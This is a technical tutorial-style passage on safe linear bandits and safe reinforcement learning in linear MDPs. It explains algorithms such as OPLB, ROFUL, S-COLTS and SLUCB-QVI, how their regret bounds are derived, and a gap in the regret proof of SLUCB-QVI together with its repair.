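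$$\eta \ge \frac{\Delta}{\Delta + 2u}.$$

The mixture earns less than $x^*$ by $(1-\eta)(r^* - r_0)$, where $r^*$ and $r_0$ are the rewards of $x^*$ and $x_0$. But its reward bonus exceeds what is needed to cover estimation error by at least $\eta(\kappa - 1)u$. The extra bonus makes up for the lost reward if

$$\kappa - 1 \ge \frac{2(r^* - r_0)}{\Delta}.$$

Rewards are at most 1, so $\kappa = 1 + 2(1-r_0)/\Delta$ always suffices. The mixture's optimistic reward estimate is then at least the true reward of $x^*$, and the estimate for the action the algorithm plays is at least as high as the mixture's. From this, the usual argument bounds each round's regret by a multiple of $\kappa$ times the uncertainty of the action played.

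For the doctor, $r_0 = 0.2$ and $\Delta = 0.3$, so $\kappa$ is about 6.3. The new drug's blend now has an optimistic reward of about 1.75. This is far more than necessary, since any $\kappa$ above $4/3$ would eventually be enough with estimates as accurate as in the example. However, the learner can't determine that beforehand.

The 2020 analysis gives regret $\tilde{O}(d\sqrt{T}/\Delta)$. In 2024 Pacchiano and colleagues refined this to

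$$\tilde{O}\Big(\Big(1 + \frac{1-r_0}{\Delta}\Big)\, d\sqrt{T}\Big).$$

Apart from the factor in brackets, this regret bound matches that of an optimistic algorithm with no safety limit. The factor is small when the safe action is nearly optimal, even if that action is close to the limit. The paper's lower bound confirms that a small gap between the safe action and the limit must add some regret.

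OPLB limits only the expected cost of a randomised policy, so some of its actions may exceed the limit. The 2024 paper introduces a variant, LC-LUCB, that applies the limit to every action. It uses the same enlarged bonus and has the same regret bound, but it requires a star-convex action set.

Neither algorithm fully settles the question about Safe-LUCB. Both observe a cost signal in every round, which Safe-LUCB does not, and Pacchiano and colleagues say their method gives $\sqrt{T}$ regret in the 2019 setting only in special cases. Sridharan and Yoo also reach order $\sqrt{T}$ with cost feedback. They study a harder setting where an adversary chooses the losses, but the learner sees the whole loss function after each round. The best earlier rate they knew of for that setting was $T^{2/3}$, from a method that explores first.

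### Choosing a direction first

A weakness of the enlarged bonus is that its factor $\kappa$ comes from worst-case constants and stays the same as the learner gathers data. *Directional Optimism for Safe Linear Bandits* (Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh, 2023) replaces this factor with a second set of actions. Its algorithm, ROFUL, keeps the estimated safe set and adds an optimistic set, which contains every action that might be safe given the data. ROFUL finds the action with the highest optimistic reward in the optimistic set, then moves it back towards the safe action, here the origin, until it passes the pessimistic test.

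The best safe action is always in the optimistic set, so the ordinary reward bonus is enough. The added loss comes from moving the chosen action back to make it safe. If that action has cost uncertainty $u$, its pessimistic cost is at most $\tau + 2u$. Multiplying the action by $\tau/(\tau + 2u)$ makes it safe and shortens it by at most a fraction $2u/\tau$. The loss is again proportional to the uncertainty, and regret is $\tilde{O}(d\sqrt{T}/\tau)$.

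In the three-drug example with $w = 2$, even the pure new drug might be safe, given what the doctor knows, and its optimistic reward of 3 is the highest. The doctor therefore chooses the new drug and then reduces its share to 0.12. As the estimates improve, the optimistic set shrinks and the safe set grows until the two nearly coincide.

Hutchinson and colleagues compared ROFUL with an enlarged-bonus algorithm on random problems with ten directions. ROFUL had lower average regret when limits were drawn between 0.25 and 1. When they were drawn between 0.05 and 0.25, the averages were similar, but ROFUL's results varied more from trial to trial. This fits the theory, which gives ROFUL the smaller regret bound when the limit is loose and the assumed bound on the reward vector's length is far from the true length.

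Working with directions also gives better regret bounds for easier problems. If the best direction beats all the others by a known margin, the learner can identify it after a number of rounds that grows only polylogarithmically with $T$. It then only has to learn how far to go in that direction, which is a one-dimensional problem, so the $\sqrt{T}$ term in the regret no longer has a factor of $d$. Another algorithm from the same paper, Safe-PE, eliminates poor directions in phases and has regret $\tilde{O}(\sqrt{dT}/\tau^2)$ when there are far fewer than $2^d$ directions. In a simulation with ten coordinate directions, ROFUL still did better, although its regret bound grows faster with $d$.

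### Random perturbation and cheaper computation

Bounds of order $d\sqrt{T}$ don't measure computation, and finding the most optimistic action is NP-hard in general. But Pacchiano and colleagues show that if the action set consists of finitely many line segments starting at the safe action, as in the drug example, LC-LUCB only has to find the last safe point on each segment and compare these points.

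Thompson sampling explores with less computation. The learner adds random noise to its estimate of the reward vector, with more noise in directions it knows less about, and plays the action that is best under the noisy estimate. In 2019, Moradipari and co-workers adapted this into a safe algorithm called Safe-LTS, which keeps the pessimistic test for costs and enlarges the noise for the same reason that OPLB enlarges the bonus. Its regret is of order $d^{3/2}\sqrt{T}/\tau$. The extra factor of $\sqrt{d}$ is usual for Thompson sampling in linear bandits. When Pacchiano and colleagues simulated Safe-LTS and LC-LUCB in ten dimensions, LC-LUCB had lower regret at all three limits they tried.

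*Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling* (Gangrade and Saligrama, 2025) perturbs the costs as well as the rewards. Its S-COLTS algorithm first finds the best action under the perturbed rewards and costs. That action may well be unsafe, so the algorithm then moves it towards the known safe action until it passes the pessimistic test. The first step has only linear constraints apart from those that define the action set, and the second is a search along a line. The comparison below comes from the paper and leaves out factors that depend on the safe action. A second-order cone program is a convex problem that is harder to solve than a linear program.

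| Method | Regret | Main computation per round |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic, such as LC-LUCB | $d\sqrt{T}$ | NP-hard in general |
| Optimistic, relaxed | $d^{3/2}\sqrt{T}$ | order $d$ second-order cone programs |
| Safe-LTS | $d^{3/2}\sqrt{T}$ | one second-order cone program |
| S-COLTS | $d^{3/2}\sqrt{T}$ | one linear objective with linear constraints |

Perturbing costs is difficult with several constraints because the noise in any one of them may rule out the best action. In simple experiments with independent noise, Gangrade and Saligrama found that the algorithm made useful choices less often as the number of constraints grew. They instead draw a single random vector, scale it by the current uncertainty, add it to the reward estimate and subtract it from every cost estimate. A draw that raises an action's estimated reward then also lowers its estimated costs. The best safe action therefore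 remains available with a constant probability, regardless of the number of constraints.

Two variants don't need a known safe action. Both may exceed the limit, but the total excess is at most of order $\sqrt{d^3T}$, even when rounds below the limit don't offset rounds above it. One of them, R-COLTS, assumes only that a safe action exists, and its bounds don't depend on the safety gap. Earlier methods with comparable guarantees had to solve NP-hard problems in every round.

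### When the safe action's cost is unknown

The perpendicular split works only if the learner knows the safe action's exact cost. A company may know that its current policy is safe without knowing by how much. Even the safe action may then fail the pessimistic test at first, so the estimated safe set could start out empty.

The remedy is to play the safe action until the learner has a good estimate of that action's gap. Pacchiano and colleagues bound the regret of this warm-up by the larger of $(1-r_0)/\Delta^2$ and $1/(1-r_0)$, times a logarithm. S-COLTS does much the same, and later returns to the safe action whenever that action's cost becomes too uncertain relative to the gap. The most recent work keeps this design. *Safe Quantum Stochastic Linear Bandits* (2026), which studies a quantum version of the problem, plays the safe action until its certified gap is at least three times a measure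 of its uncertainty. Only then does the algorithm start moving other actions back towards the safe one. Kitamura and colleagues use a similar rule in their bandit algorithm OPLB-SP. Because OPLB-SP starts from a safe policy instead of a safe action, it has no single vector to split along.

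## How can every step be kept safe in a linear MDP?

In a bandit, a cautious choice lowers only the immediate reward, but in an MDP it also affects which state comes next. The learner therefore needs a safe action in every state it might reach, and it needs optimistic estimates of future reward even though it may use only some of the safe actions. Amani and colleagues addressed both problems in 2021 with SLUCB-QVI (safe linear UCB Q/V iteration). The algorithm makes the same backward pass as LSVI-UCB, but it picks actions only from an estimated safe set and enlarges the bonus as OPLB does.

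### What the learner has to know beforehand

SLUCB-QVI aims to keep $c_h(s_h^k, a_h^k) \le \tau$ at every step, with high probability. Besides a linear MDP, Amani and colleagues assume that:

- in every state $s$, the learner knows a safe action $a_0(s)$ and its exact cost $c_0$, which is strictly below $\tau$;
- in every state, the set of feature vectors $\{\phi(s,a)\}$ is star-convex around the safe one, $\phi(s,a_0(s))$;
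- feature vectors have length at most 1, and the unknown reward and cost vectors have length at most $\sqrt{d}$;
- the noise in measured costs has mean zero and is $\sigma$-subGaussian.

The safe cost $c_0$ may differ between states and steps, though the notation below omits this. The smallest safety gap $\Delta = \tau - c_0$ over all states and steps determines the regret bound.

The assumption about safe actions is much stronger than its bandit counterpart. A doctor with a fixed set of drugs needs one safe drug, but a drone needs a safe manoeuvre in every state, including states it has never visited. This rules out traps, which are states where every action is unsafe. Since costs are linear, the known costs of the safe actions determine $\gamma_h$ on the whole span of their feature vectors. If $d$ of those vectors are linearly independent, the learner can solve for $\gamma_h$ before the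 first episode. So the learner only has to learn about costs if the safe vectors leave some directions uncovered, for example because the safe action is hovering and it has nearly the same features in every state.

Methods without a known safe action have to accept some violation. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) divides earlier work on step-wise limits into methods that satisfy the limit with high probability, which start from known safe actions or policies, and methods that only bound the total excess cost.

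Star-convexity is also a stronger assumption here than in a bandit, because it restricts the dynamics. Transitions are linear in the features, so the next state after a blend of an action $a$ and the safe action must be distributed as if the drone had picked one of the two at random, with the blend weights as probabilities. A throttle setting that reliably moves the drone half as far as $a$ does is not such a blend.

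One-hot features fail the assumption too, because no action's feature vector lies between two different one-hot vectors. SLUCB-QVI therefore doesn't cover tabular problems, even though every tabular problem is a linear MDP. *Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints* (Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car approaching an intersection. The car can slow down and let the traffic pass, or accelerate and merge ahead of it, but no continuous path of permitted actions connects the two.

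### One episode of SLUCB-QVI

Safe-LUCB and ROFUL used the zero vector as the safe action, but no action in a linear MDP can have zero as its feature vector. Each action's transition probabilities must sum to one, which puts all feature vectors on a hyperplane that does not pass through the origin. SLUCB-QVI therefore splits feature vectors the way OPLB does for a safe action with a known cost.

Let $\phi_0 = \phi(s,a_0(s))$ be the safe feature vector in state $s$, and let $e = \phi_0/\|\phi_0\|$ be the unit vector in the same direction. Any feature vector $\phi$ has a part along $e$ and a perpendicular remainder $\phi^\perp = \phi - \langle \phi, e\rangle e$. Its cost splits in the same way:

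$$\langle \phi, \gamma_h \rangle = \frac{\langle \phi, e\rangle}{\|\phi_0\|}\, c_0 + \langle \phi^\perp, \gamma_h \rangle .$$

The learner knows the first term exactly and has to estimate only the second. If hovering has features $(1,0)$ and costs 0.2, and sprinting has features $(0,1)$, then throttle $\alpha$ has features $(1-\alpha, \alpha)$. The known part of its cost is $0.2(1-\alpha)$, and the uncertain part is $\alpha$ times the cost of sprinting.

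Before each episode, the algorithm goes backward from step $H$ to step 1. At each step $h$ it does the following:

1. It estimates costs. From every cost measured at step $h$ in earlier episodes, it subtracts the known part, and it fits what is left to the perpendicular remainders by regularised least squares. The result is an estimate $\hat\gamma$.
2. It builds the estimated safe set $\mathcal{A}_h^k(s)$, which contains every action whose features satisfy
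$$\frac{\langle \phi, e\rangle}{\|\phi_0\|}\, c_0 + \langle \phi^\perp, \hat\gamma\rangle + \beta\,\|\phi^\perp\|_{(\Lambda_h^\perp)^{\dagger}} \le \tau .$$
3. It estimates values. For each earlier visit to step $h$, it forms the target
$$y_i = r_h(s_h^i,a_h^i) + \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}_{h+1}^k(s_{h+1}^i)} Q_{h+1}^k(s_{h+1}^i,a),$$
and fits the targets to the full feature vectors to get a weight vector $w_h$.
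4. It adds an enlarged bonus and caps the result:
$$Q_h^k(s,a) = \min\big\{ \langle w_h, \phi(s,a)\rangle + \kappa\beta\,\|\phi(s,a)\|_{\Lambda_h^{-1}},\; H \big\}.$$

During the episode, the learner takes the action in $\mathcal{A}_h^k(s)$ with the largest $Q_h^k(s,a)$. The algorithm differs from LSVI-UCB in the cost regression, the factor $\kappa$ and the restricted maximum. For brevity, the formulas use a single radius $\beta$ that is large enough for both regressions. The matrix $\Lambda_h^\perp$ is $\Lambda_h$ with the direction $e$ projected out. It has no ordinary inverse because it is zero in that direction, so the formula uses the pseudo-inverse, written with a dagger.

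The direction $e$ depends on the current state, while the data come from many states, so each state has its own cost regression. This sounds hopeless when there are infinitely many states, but the algorithm needs only the states that it has visited, and it doesn't need a new matrix inverse for each of them. The uncertainty in step 2 follows from the ordinary $\Lambda_h^{-1}$:

$$\|\phi^\perp\|^2_{(\Lambda_h^\perp)^\dagger} = \|\phi\|^2_{\Lambda_h^{-1}} - \frac{(e^\top \Lambda_h^{-1}\phi)^2}{e^\top \Lambda_h^{-1} e}.$$

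The formula also shows that removing a known direction never increases uncertainty. Pacchiano and colleagues proved this for OPLB in 2020 by writing the inverse in block form. Roknilamouki and colleagues later replaced the perpendicular remainder with the difference $\phi(s,a) - \phi(s,a_0(s))$. The learner then subtracts the known safe cost from each measurement and uses a single cost regression for every state.

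### Why no action breaks the limit

Suppose the true cost vector lies in the confidence ellipsoid. The error in the estimated cost of $\phi^\perp$ is then at most $\beta\|\phi^\perp\|_{(\Lambda_h^\perp)^\dagger}$, and so

$$c_h(s,a) \;\le\; \frac{\langle \phi, e\rangle}{\|\phi_0\|}\, c_0 + \langle \phi^\perp, \hat\gamma\rangle + \beta\,\|\phi^\perp\|_{(\Lambda_h^\perp)^\dagger} \;\le\; \tau$$

for every action in the estimated safe set. The set is never empty, because it always contains the safe action.

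A bandit learner needs only one confidence ellipsoid per round, but SLUCB-QVI uses a different one for each state, and there may be infinitely many states. The guarantees for all these ellipsoids still hold at once. The noise $\varepsilon_i$ in a past measurement does not depend on which state the learner is considering now. Apart from a small bias due to the penalty, the error in $\hat\gamma$ comes from the sum of $\phi_i^\perp \varepsilon_i$. By the inequality above, this sum is no larger in its own norm than the sum of $\phi_i\varepsilon_i$ is in the norm of $\Lambda_h^{-1}$. The theorem of Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári bounds the second sum for all episodes at once. The learner therefore has to allow for only $H$ possible failures, one per step, regardless of the number of states.

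This proof doesn't use rewards, transitions or value functions, so safety would hold even if the value estimates were completely wrong. In that case, however, the drone would learn little and might never do anything except hover.

### The optimism lemma

LSVI-UCB has low regret because its estimated values are never below the true optimal values. Restricting the maximum to $\mathcal{A}_h^k(s)$ endangers this property, since the best safe action may still fail the pessimistic test. Amani and colleagues show that optimism survives if

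$$\kappa = \frac{2H}{\Delta} + 1 .$$

Let $V_h^k(s)$ be the largest $Q_h^k(s,a)$ over the estimated safe set, and let $V^*$ be the value of the best safe policy. The lemma is that $V_h^k(s) \ge V_h^*(s)$ for every state $s$ and step $h$. The proof is by backward induction from step $H+1$, where both values are zero. Suppose the inequality holds at step $h+1$, and let $a^*$ be the best safe action in state $s$ at step $h$. If $a^*$ is in the estimated safe set, the argument for LSVI-UCB applies unchanged.

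If it isn't, let $u = \beta\|\phi^\perp(s,a^*)\|_{(\Lambda_h^\perp)^\dagger}$ be the uncertainty about its cost. As in the argument for OPLB, the pessimistic test already permits the blend that lies a fraction

$$\eta = \frac{\Delta}{\Delta + 2u}$$

of the way from the safe action to $a^*$. Star-convexity guarantees that an action with these features exists.

Stopping at the blend loses at most $(1-\eta)H$ in reward. The optimal action-value function is linear in the features, so the blend has value $\eta V_h^*(s) + (1-\eta)Q_h^*(s,a_0)$, which is at least $\eta V_h^*(s)$.

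The bonus has to cover this loss. By the induction assumption, the regression in step 3 estimates something at least as large as $Q_h^*$, with an error of at most $\beta$ times the width of the blend's features. (The width of a vector $x$ is $\|x\|_{\Lambda_h^{-1}}$.) After covering the error, the bonus has $(\kappa-1)\beta$ times that width to spare. Removing the known direction can only reduce a width, and the blend's perpendicular remainder is $\eta$ times that of $a^*$, so the spare bonus is at least $(\kappa-1)\eta u$. It covers the loss if

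$$(\kappa - 1)\,\eta u \;\ge\; (1-\eta)H .$$

Since $(1-\eta)/\eta = 2u/\Delta$, the uncertainty $u$ cancels, leaving $\kappa - 1 \ge 2H/\Delta$. The cap at $H$ is harmless because the true value can't exceed $H$.

For a drone with $H = 3$ and $\Delta = 0.3$, the multiplier is $\kappa = 21$. Suppose the best safe action is worth 2 and $u = 0.6$. Then $\eta = 0.2$, so the learner can go at least a fifth of the way from hovering to the best safe action. That blend may be worth as little as 0.4, which is 1.6 less than the best safe action, but the spare bonus is at least $20 \times 0.2 \times 0.6 = 2.4$, enough to cover the difference.

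With $H = 1$, the formula gives $1 + 2/\Delta$, the multiplier from the 2020 analysis of OPLB. The extra factor of $H$ arises because a cautious action now may lose reward at every later step. The multipliers don't compound across steps because the proof restores full optimism at each step before moving back to the previous one.

$\kappa$ is often far larger than necessary. The proof drops the value of the safe action, and keeping it would replace $H$ with $V_h^*(s) - Q_h^*(s,a_0)$, the reward lost by taking the safe action once and acting optimally afterwards. If the drone never loses more than 0.5 reward by hovering for one step, a multiplier of about 4.3 would be enough. The learner doesn't know this bound at the start, so it has to use 21.

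The lemma only requires an extra bonus of $2H/\Delta$ times the uncertainty about *cost*, which is usually much smaller than the uncertainty about value. Roknilamouki and colleagues therefore leave the ordinary bonus unchanged and add a second one of this size.

### The regret bound

As published, the theorem for SLUCB-QVI says that with high probability the algorithm never breaks the limit and has regret

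$$R_K = \tilde{O}\big(\kappa\sqrt{d^3H^3T}\big).$$

In 2025, Roknilamouki and colleagues found a gap in the proof of this regret bound. The proof relies on a covering argument that is valid only when the learner maximises over a fixed set of actions. The safety guarantee doesn't depend on that argument, so it still holds.

Apart from the covering step, the regret proof closely follows the one for LSVI-UCB, with a factor of $1+\kappa$ in place of 2. With $\kappa = 21$, this makes the main term 11 times as large. The bound grows with $\sqrt{K}$, so the drone would need 121 times as many episodes before it guaranteed the same average loss. The bound also depends more strongly on episode length than the formula shows, because $\kappa$ itself contains a factor of $H$.

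### If the safety gap is unknown

The algorithm uses the safe action's exact cost to split the features and to set $\kappa$, but an operator may know only that the action is safe. In that case, Amani and colleagues have the algorithm play the safe action until its average measured cost gives a reliable estimate of the gap, as Pacchiano and colleagues do for bandits.

After $n$ plays, the average is within $w_n = 2\sqrt{\log K/n}$ of the true cost $c_0$ with high probability, if the noise has scale 1. The learner stops as soon as the average plus $3w_n$ is at most $\tau$. The average can't be more than $w_n$ below $c_0$, so stopping implies $2w_n \le \Delta$. It also can't be more than $w_n$ above $c_0$, so the learner stops at the latest when $4w_n \le \Delta$. Solving both for $n$ gives

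$$\frac{16\log K}{\Delta^2} \;\le\; n \;\le\; \frac{64\log K}{\Delta^2}.$$

When the learner stops, $2w_n$ lies between about $\Delta/2$ and $\Delta$, so the learner can use it as a cautious estimate of the gap. Doing so at most roughly doubles $\kappa$. From then on, the learner estimates the cost vector in every direction, including that of the safe action.

With $K = 10{,}000$ and $\Delta = 0.3$, this takes between about 1,640 and 6,550 plays. With $\Delta = 0.03$, it would take at least 164,000. Each step occurs only once per episode, so the drone would still be hovering after all 10,000 episodes.

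These numbers are for one state at one step. If the safe cost differs between states, the averaging has to be repeated in each one, which loses the benefit of using features instead of a table. But safe costs are linear in the features, so a regression could pool the data from all states. The bandit algorithm S-COLTS, which returns to the safe action whenever that action's cost is too uncertain, suggests how this might work. The warm-up length should then depend on $d$ and not on the number of states.

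### Searching the estimated safe set

Choosing the best action in $\mathcal{A}_h^k(s)$ can be intractable even when the set of feature vectors is convex. The optimistic estimate is a linear function plus a norm, so it is convex. Maximising a convex function over a convex set is hard in general, because the function may have many local maxima on the boundary. Pacchiano and colleagues note that optimistic bandit algorithms without a safety limit face the same difficulty.

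Finite star-convex sets, which consist of finitely many line segments from the safe feature vector, avoid the difficulty here as they do for LC-LUCB. A convex function on a segment is largest at one of the ends, so the learner only has to compare the safe action and the last permitted point on each segment. If the far end of a segment has a pessimistic cost $p$ above $\tau$, the last permitted point lies a fraction $\Delta/(p - c_0)$ of the way along.

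In a bandit, the learner does this search once per round. SLUCB-QVI must also search at every stored next state, because its regression targets contain a maximum over the estimated safe set. With $H = 3$ and $K = 10{,}000$, that is about 100 million searches. LSVI-UCB computes as many maxima, but over a fixed set of actions.

### RSLUCB-QVI: limiting the expected cost of a random choice

Amani and colleagues' second algorithm, RSLUCB-QVI, does not need star-convexity. In each state it chooses a probability distribution $\rho$ over actions, and the limit applies only to the expected cost of the action it draws. This expected cost is $\langle \phi_\rho, \gamma_h\rangle$, where $\phi_\rho = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\rho}[\phi(s,a)]$ is the average feature vector. The algorithm can therefore treat a distribution as a single action with features $\phi_\rho$ and apply the same pessimistic test to it. The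 blends that the optimism lemma needs now always exist. For example, to go a fifth of the way from hovering to sprinting, the drone sprints with probability 0.2. The lemma holds with the same $\kappa$, and the published regret bound is again $\tilde{O}(\kappa\sqrt{d^3H^3T})$. This algorithm also maximizes over a set that depends on the data, so the objection to the first regret proof applies here too.

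The one change is that the cap at $H$ has to come after averaging over actions. Suppose the best safe choice is worth 2, but the drone may take it only with probability 0.2. If that choice's estimated value is capped at 3 before averaging, and hovering has an estimated value of 0.5, the blend's estimate is $0.2\times 3 + 0.8\times 0.5 = 1$. This is below the true optimum of 2, however large the bonus was before the cap.

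Randomising can also make the computation easier. If the learner computes a bonus for each action and then averages, its objective is linear in the action probabilities. With finitely many actions, it maximises this linear function under one convex safety constraint, which standard solvers do quickly. For multi-armed bandits with one cost limit, Pacchiano and colleagues prove that some optimal policy uses at most two actions. The same argument applies in each state of an MDP once the values of the next states are fixed. If the two actions have costs $c_1 < \tau < c_2$, the policy takes the costlier one with probability $(\tau - c_1)/(c_2 - c_1)$.

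Whether randomising earns more reward depends on the features. If the feature vectors in every state form a convex set, each average $\phi_\rho$ is the feature vector of some action with the same expected reward, cost and distribution over next states. A deterministic policy can then earn as much reward while keeping every action within the limit. RSLUCB-QVI is useful when there is no such action, as in tabular problems or at the intersection.

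In their 2024 paper, Pacchiano and colleagues describe the 2021 work as limiting cost only in expectation. This is true of RSLUCB-QVI, but SLUCB-QVI limits the cost of every action. Under RSLUCB-QVI, the drone may toss a fair coin to choose between actions that cost 0.2 and 0.8, because their average cost just meets a limit of 0.5. If it does this at each of three steps, at least one step costs 0.8 in seven flights out of eight, yet all of these flights count as safe.

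## Where did the first regret proof fail, and when does the repair work?

The regret proof for SLUCB-QVI uses LSVI-UCB's bound on the error in estimated values. Roknilamouki and colleagues found that the covering argument behind that bound fails when the learner maximises only over actions it estimates to be safe. If the feature vectors form star-convex sets, the proof can be repaired with little loss. Otherwise, the repair requires a different assumption and a separate exploration phase.

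### A maximum over a moving set

LSVI-UCB needs to cover only its action-value functions, because the value functions then follow. Suppose $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ differ by at most $\varepsilon$ for every action. The best action under $Q_1$ is worth at most $\varepsilon$ less under $Q_2$, and the reverse is also true, so

$$\Big|\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}} Q_1(s,a) - \max_{a\in\mathcal{A}} Q_2(s,a)\Big| \le \varepsilon .$$

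This inequality requires both maxima to run over the same set $\mathcal{A}$. In SLUCB-QVI they generally don't, because the learner computes its estimated safe set from measured costs. Suppose a drone has two actions worth 1 and 2, and the cost limit is 0.5. If the better action's pessimistic cost rises from 0.4999 to 0.5001, that action leaves the estimated safe set, and the state's value drops from 2 to 1 even though the action values haven't changed.

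The proof also cannot treat the estimated safe set as fixed, because the learner computes it from the same past episodes it uses in the regression.

Amani and colleagues state the borrowed result as a theorem with two parts, one bounding the error in estimated costs and the other bounding the error in estimated values. The cost bound is correct, and it is the only part of the theorem that the safety proof uses. The optimism lemma and the regret bound also need the value bound, whose proof doesn't justify its radius $\beta$. Given a valid radius, the algebra of the optimism lemma still works.

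### Changing the objective and the constraint separately

Roknilamouki and colleagues find a valid radius with a technique they call Objective-Constraint Decomposition. They assume that the known safe action has zero cost, so their limit $\tau$ equals the safety gap $\Delta$. If the safe action has a nonzero cost, they first subtract it from the limit. The formulas below use $\Delta$ where the paper has $\tau$.

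Write $x = \phi(s,a) - \phi(s,a_0(s))$ for the difference between an action's feature vector and the safe one. Every value function that the algorithm can produce has the form

$$V(s) = \max_a f(s,a) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \langle x, \gamma\rangle + \|x\|_{A'} \le \Delta,$$

capped at $H$. The objective $f$ is the estimated value plus bonuses. The left side of the constraint is the pessimistic cost, which depends on the estimated cost vector $\gamma$ and on a matrix $A'$ that describes its uncertainty.

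To compare two such functions, $V_1$ and $V_2$, the proof introduces a function $V_3$ with the objective of $V_1$ and the constraint of $V_2$. Then

$$|V_1(s) - V_2(s)| \le |V_1(s) - V_3(s)| + |V_3(s) - V_2(s)| .$$

$V_2$ and $V_3$ have the same constraint, so they maximise over the same actions and the old argument applies. They differ by no more than their objectives do. $V_1$ and $V_3$ have the same objective but permit different actions. (The outline in the paper and the conference slides by Roknilamouki and colleagues mix up these two pairs, but the appendix has them right.)

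Star-convexity bounds the difference between $V_1$ and $V_3$. Let

$$D = \|\gamma_1 - \gamma_2\| + \sqrt{\|A'_1 - A'_2\|_F}$$

measure how far apart the two constraints are, where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Feature vectors have length at most 1, so $x$ has length at most 2, and an action's pessimistic costs under the two constraints differ by at most $2D$. Let $a_1$ be the best action for $V_1$. Under the constraint of $V_3$, its pessimistic cost is at most $\Delta + 2D$, which may be slightly too much. But the pessimistic cost is proportional to the length of $x$, so multiplying $x$ by

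$$\alpha = \frac{\Delta}{\Delta + 2D}$$

brings the cost down to $\Delta$ or less. (The paper leaves out the 2, which affects only constants.) Star-convexity guarantees that an action with these features exists. It is worth at most $(1-\alpha)M$ less than $a_1$, where $M$ is polynomial in $d$, $H$ and $K$. So $V_1$ exceeds $V_3$ by at most $2DM/\Delta$, and swapping their roles gives the same bound in the other direction.

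The optimism lemma uses a similar blend with the safe action to make up for uncertainty about the true cost. Here, the blend makes up for the difference between two estimates. The drone's two actions were unrelated and could not be blended, so its value could jump.

A fine enough grid over the parameters of $f$ and the constraint now covers all the value functions, and the number of functions needed satisfies

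$$\log \mathcal{N}_\varepsilon = O\Big(d^2 \log \frac{M}{\varepsilon\Delta}\Big),$$

with a possibly larger $M$ that is still polynomial. The gap appears because a small gap makes the value more sensitive to the constraint. With $\Delta = 0.3$ and $D = 0.01$, $\alpha$ is about 0.94. With $\Delta = 0.03$ and the same $D$, it is only 0.6, and $D$ has to be ten times smaller to bring it back to 0.94. A smaller gap therefore needs a finer grid, but the number of grid points enters the error bound only through its logarithm.

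### The corrected theorem

The new radius for estimated values is

$$\beta_1 = c\,dH\sqrt{\log\frac{dK}{\Delta\delta}}$$

for some constant $c$. The radius for costs, $\beta_2$, is still of order $\sqrt{d}$ up to logarithms. With probability at least $1-3\delta$, the learner never breaks the limit and has regret

$$R_K = \tilde{O}\Big(\Big(\beta_1 H + \frac{\beta_2 H^2}{\Delta}\Big)\sqrt{dK}\Big).$$

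Roknilamouki and colleagues summarise this in their abstract as $\tilde{O}\big((1+\tfrac{1}{\tau})\sqrt{\log(\tfrac{1}{\tau})\,d^3H^4K}\big)$. The factor $\sqrt{\log(1/\tau)}$ can't be taken literally, because the formula would give zero regret at $\tau = 1$, where the limit rules nothing out. The theorem itself adds $\log(1/\Delta)$ to the other logarithms inside $\beta_1$. With $d = 10$, $K = 10{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.01$, this raises $\beta_1$ by about 4% for a gap of 0.3 and by about 20% for a gap of 0.001, which matters far less than the factor $1/\Delta$ elsewhere in the bound.

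The corrected bound is actually better than the original claim. Substituting the two radii gives

$$R_K = \tilde{O}\Big(d^{3/2}H^2\sqrt{K} + \frac{dH^2\sqrt{K}}{\Delta}\Big).$$

In the bound claimed for SLUCB-QVI, the gap term was of order $d^{3/2}H^3\sqrt{K}/\Delta$, which is larger than in the corrected theorem by a factor of $\sqrt{d}\,H$, or about 9.5 for $d = 10$ and $H = 3$. The improvement comes from replacing SLUCB-QVI's single enlarged bonus with a separate bonus for uncertainty about costs, not from the new covering argument. The corrected theorem therefore covers a modified algorithm and not SLUCB-QVI as published.

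The theorem also does not cover RSLUCB-QVI, whose proof has the same gap. The same repair should work for that algorithm even without star-convexity, because a learner that randomises can always mix its choice with the safe action.

### What goes wrong without star-convexity

Star-convexity lets the learner gather information safely, and it also keeps the value functions from jumping. Either can fail without the other.

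Suppose a drone has two actions, hovering with features $(1,0)$ and sprinting with features $(0,1)$, and the limit on safety cost is 0.5. Hovering is known to be safe. Sprinting has a safety cost of either 0.4 or 0.6, and only sprinting can reveal which. If the drone must stay safe with probability at least $1-\delta$ when the cost is 0.6, the probability that it ever sprints during the run can be at most $\delta$. The two cases produce identical data until the first sprint, so the same bound applies when the cost is 0.4. Suppose also that each episode has one step and sprinting earns 0.5 more reward than hovering. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $K = 10{,}000$ episodes, the expected regret when sprinting is safe is then at least $0.99 \times 0.5 \times 10{,}000 = 4{,}950$. This lower bound holds for every algorithm that meets the safety requirement, and it grows in proportion to $K$.

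Amani and colleagues use a similar pair of actions to illustrate the need for star-convexity. But their limit is 2 and costs never exceed 1, so a learner that used this fact could safely try both actions.

Roknilamouki and colleagues give another example where the learner can gather information but the covering argument still fails. The states are $s = 1, 2, \dots, n$, and an action is a number $a$ in $[0,\tfrac13]$ or $[\tfrac23,1]$. Its value is $Q(s,a) = a$, and the learner may take it if $\gamma s a \le \tau$. The lemma doesn't specify $\tau$, but the numbers in its proof fit $\tau = \tfrac23$. With $\gamma = 1/i$, the learner may then take any action up to $2i/(3s)$. The table shows the value of the best permitted action for four states and four values of $\gamma$.

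| | $s=1$ | $s=2$ | $s=3$ | $s=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\gamma = 1$ | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/9 | 1/6 |
| $\gamma = 1/2$ | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| $\gamma = 1/3$ | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| $\gamma = 1/4$ | 1 | 1 | 8/9 | 2/3 |

Each row is one value function. Every diagonal entry is $\tfrac23$, and every entry above it in the same column is at most $\tfrac13$, so any two rows differ by at least $\tfrac13$ in at least one column. No function can therefore be closer than $\tfrac16$ to two rows. A cover with accuracy better than $\tfrac16$ needs at least $n$ functions, one per state, even though the class has a single parameter.

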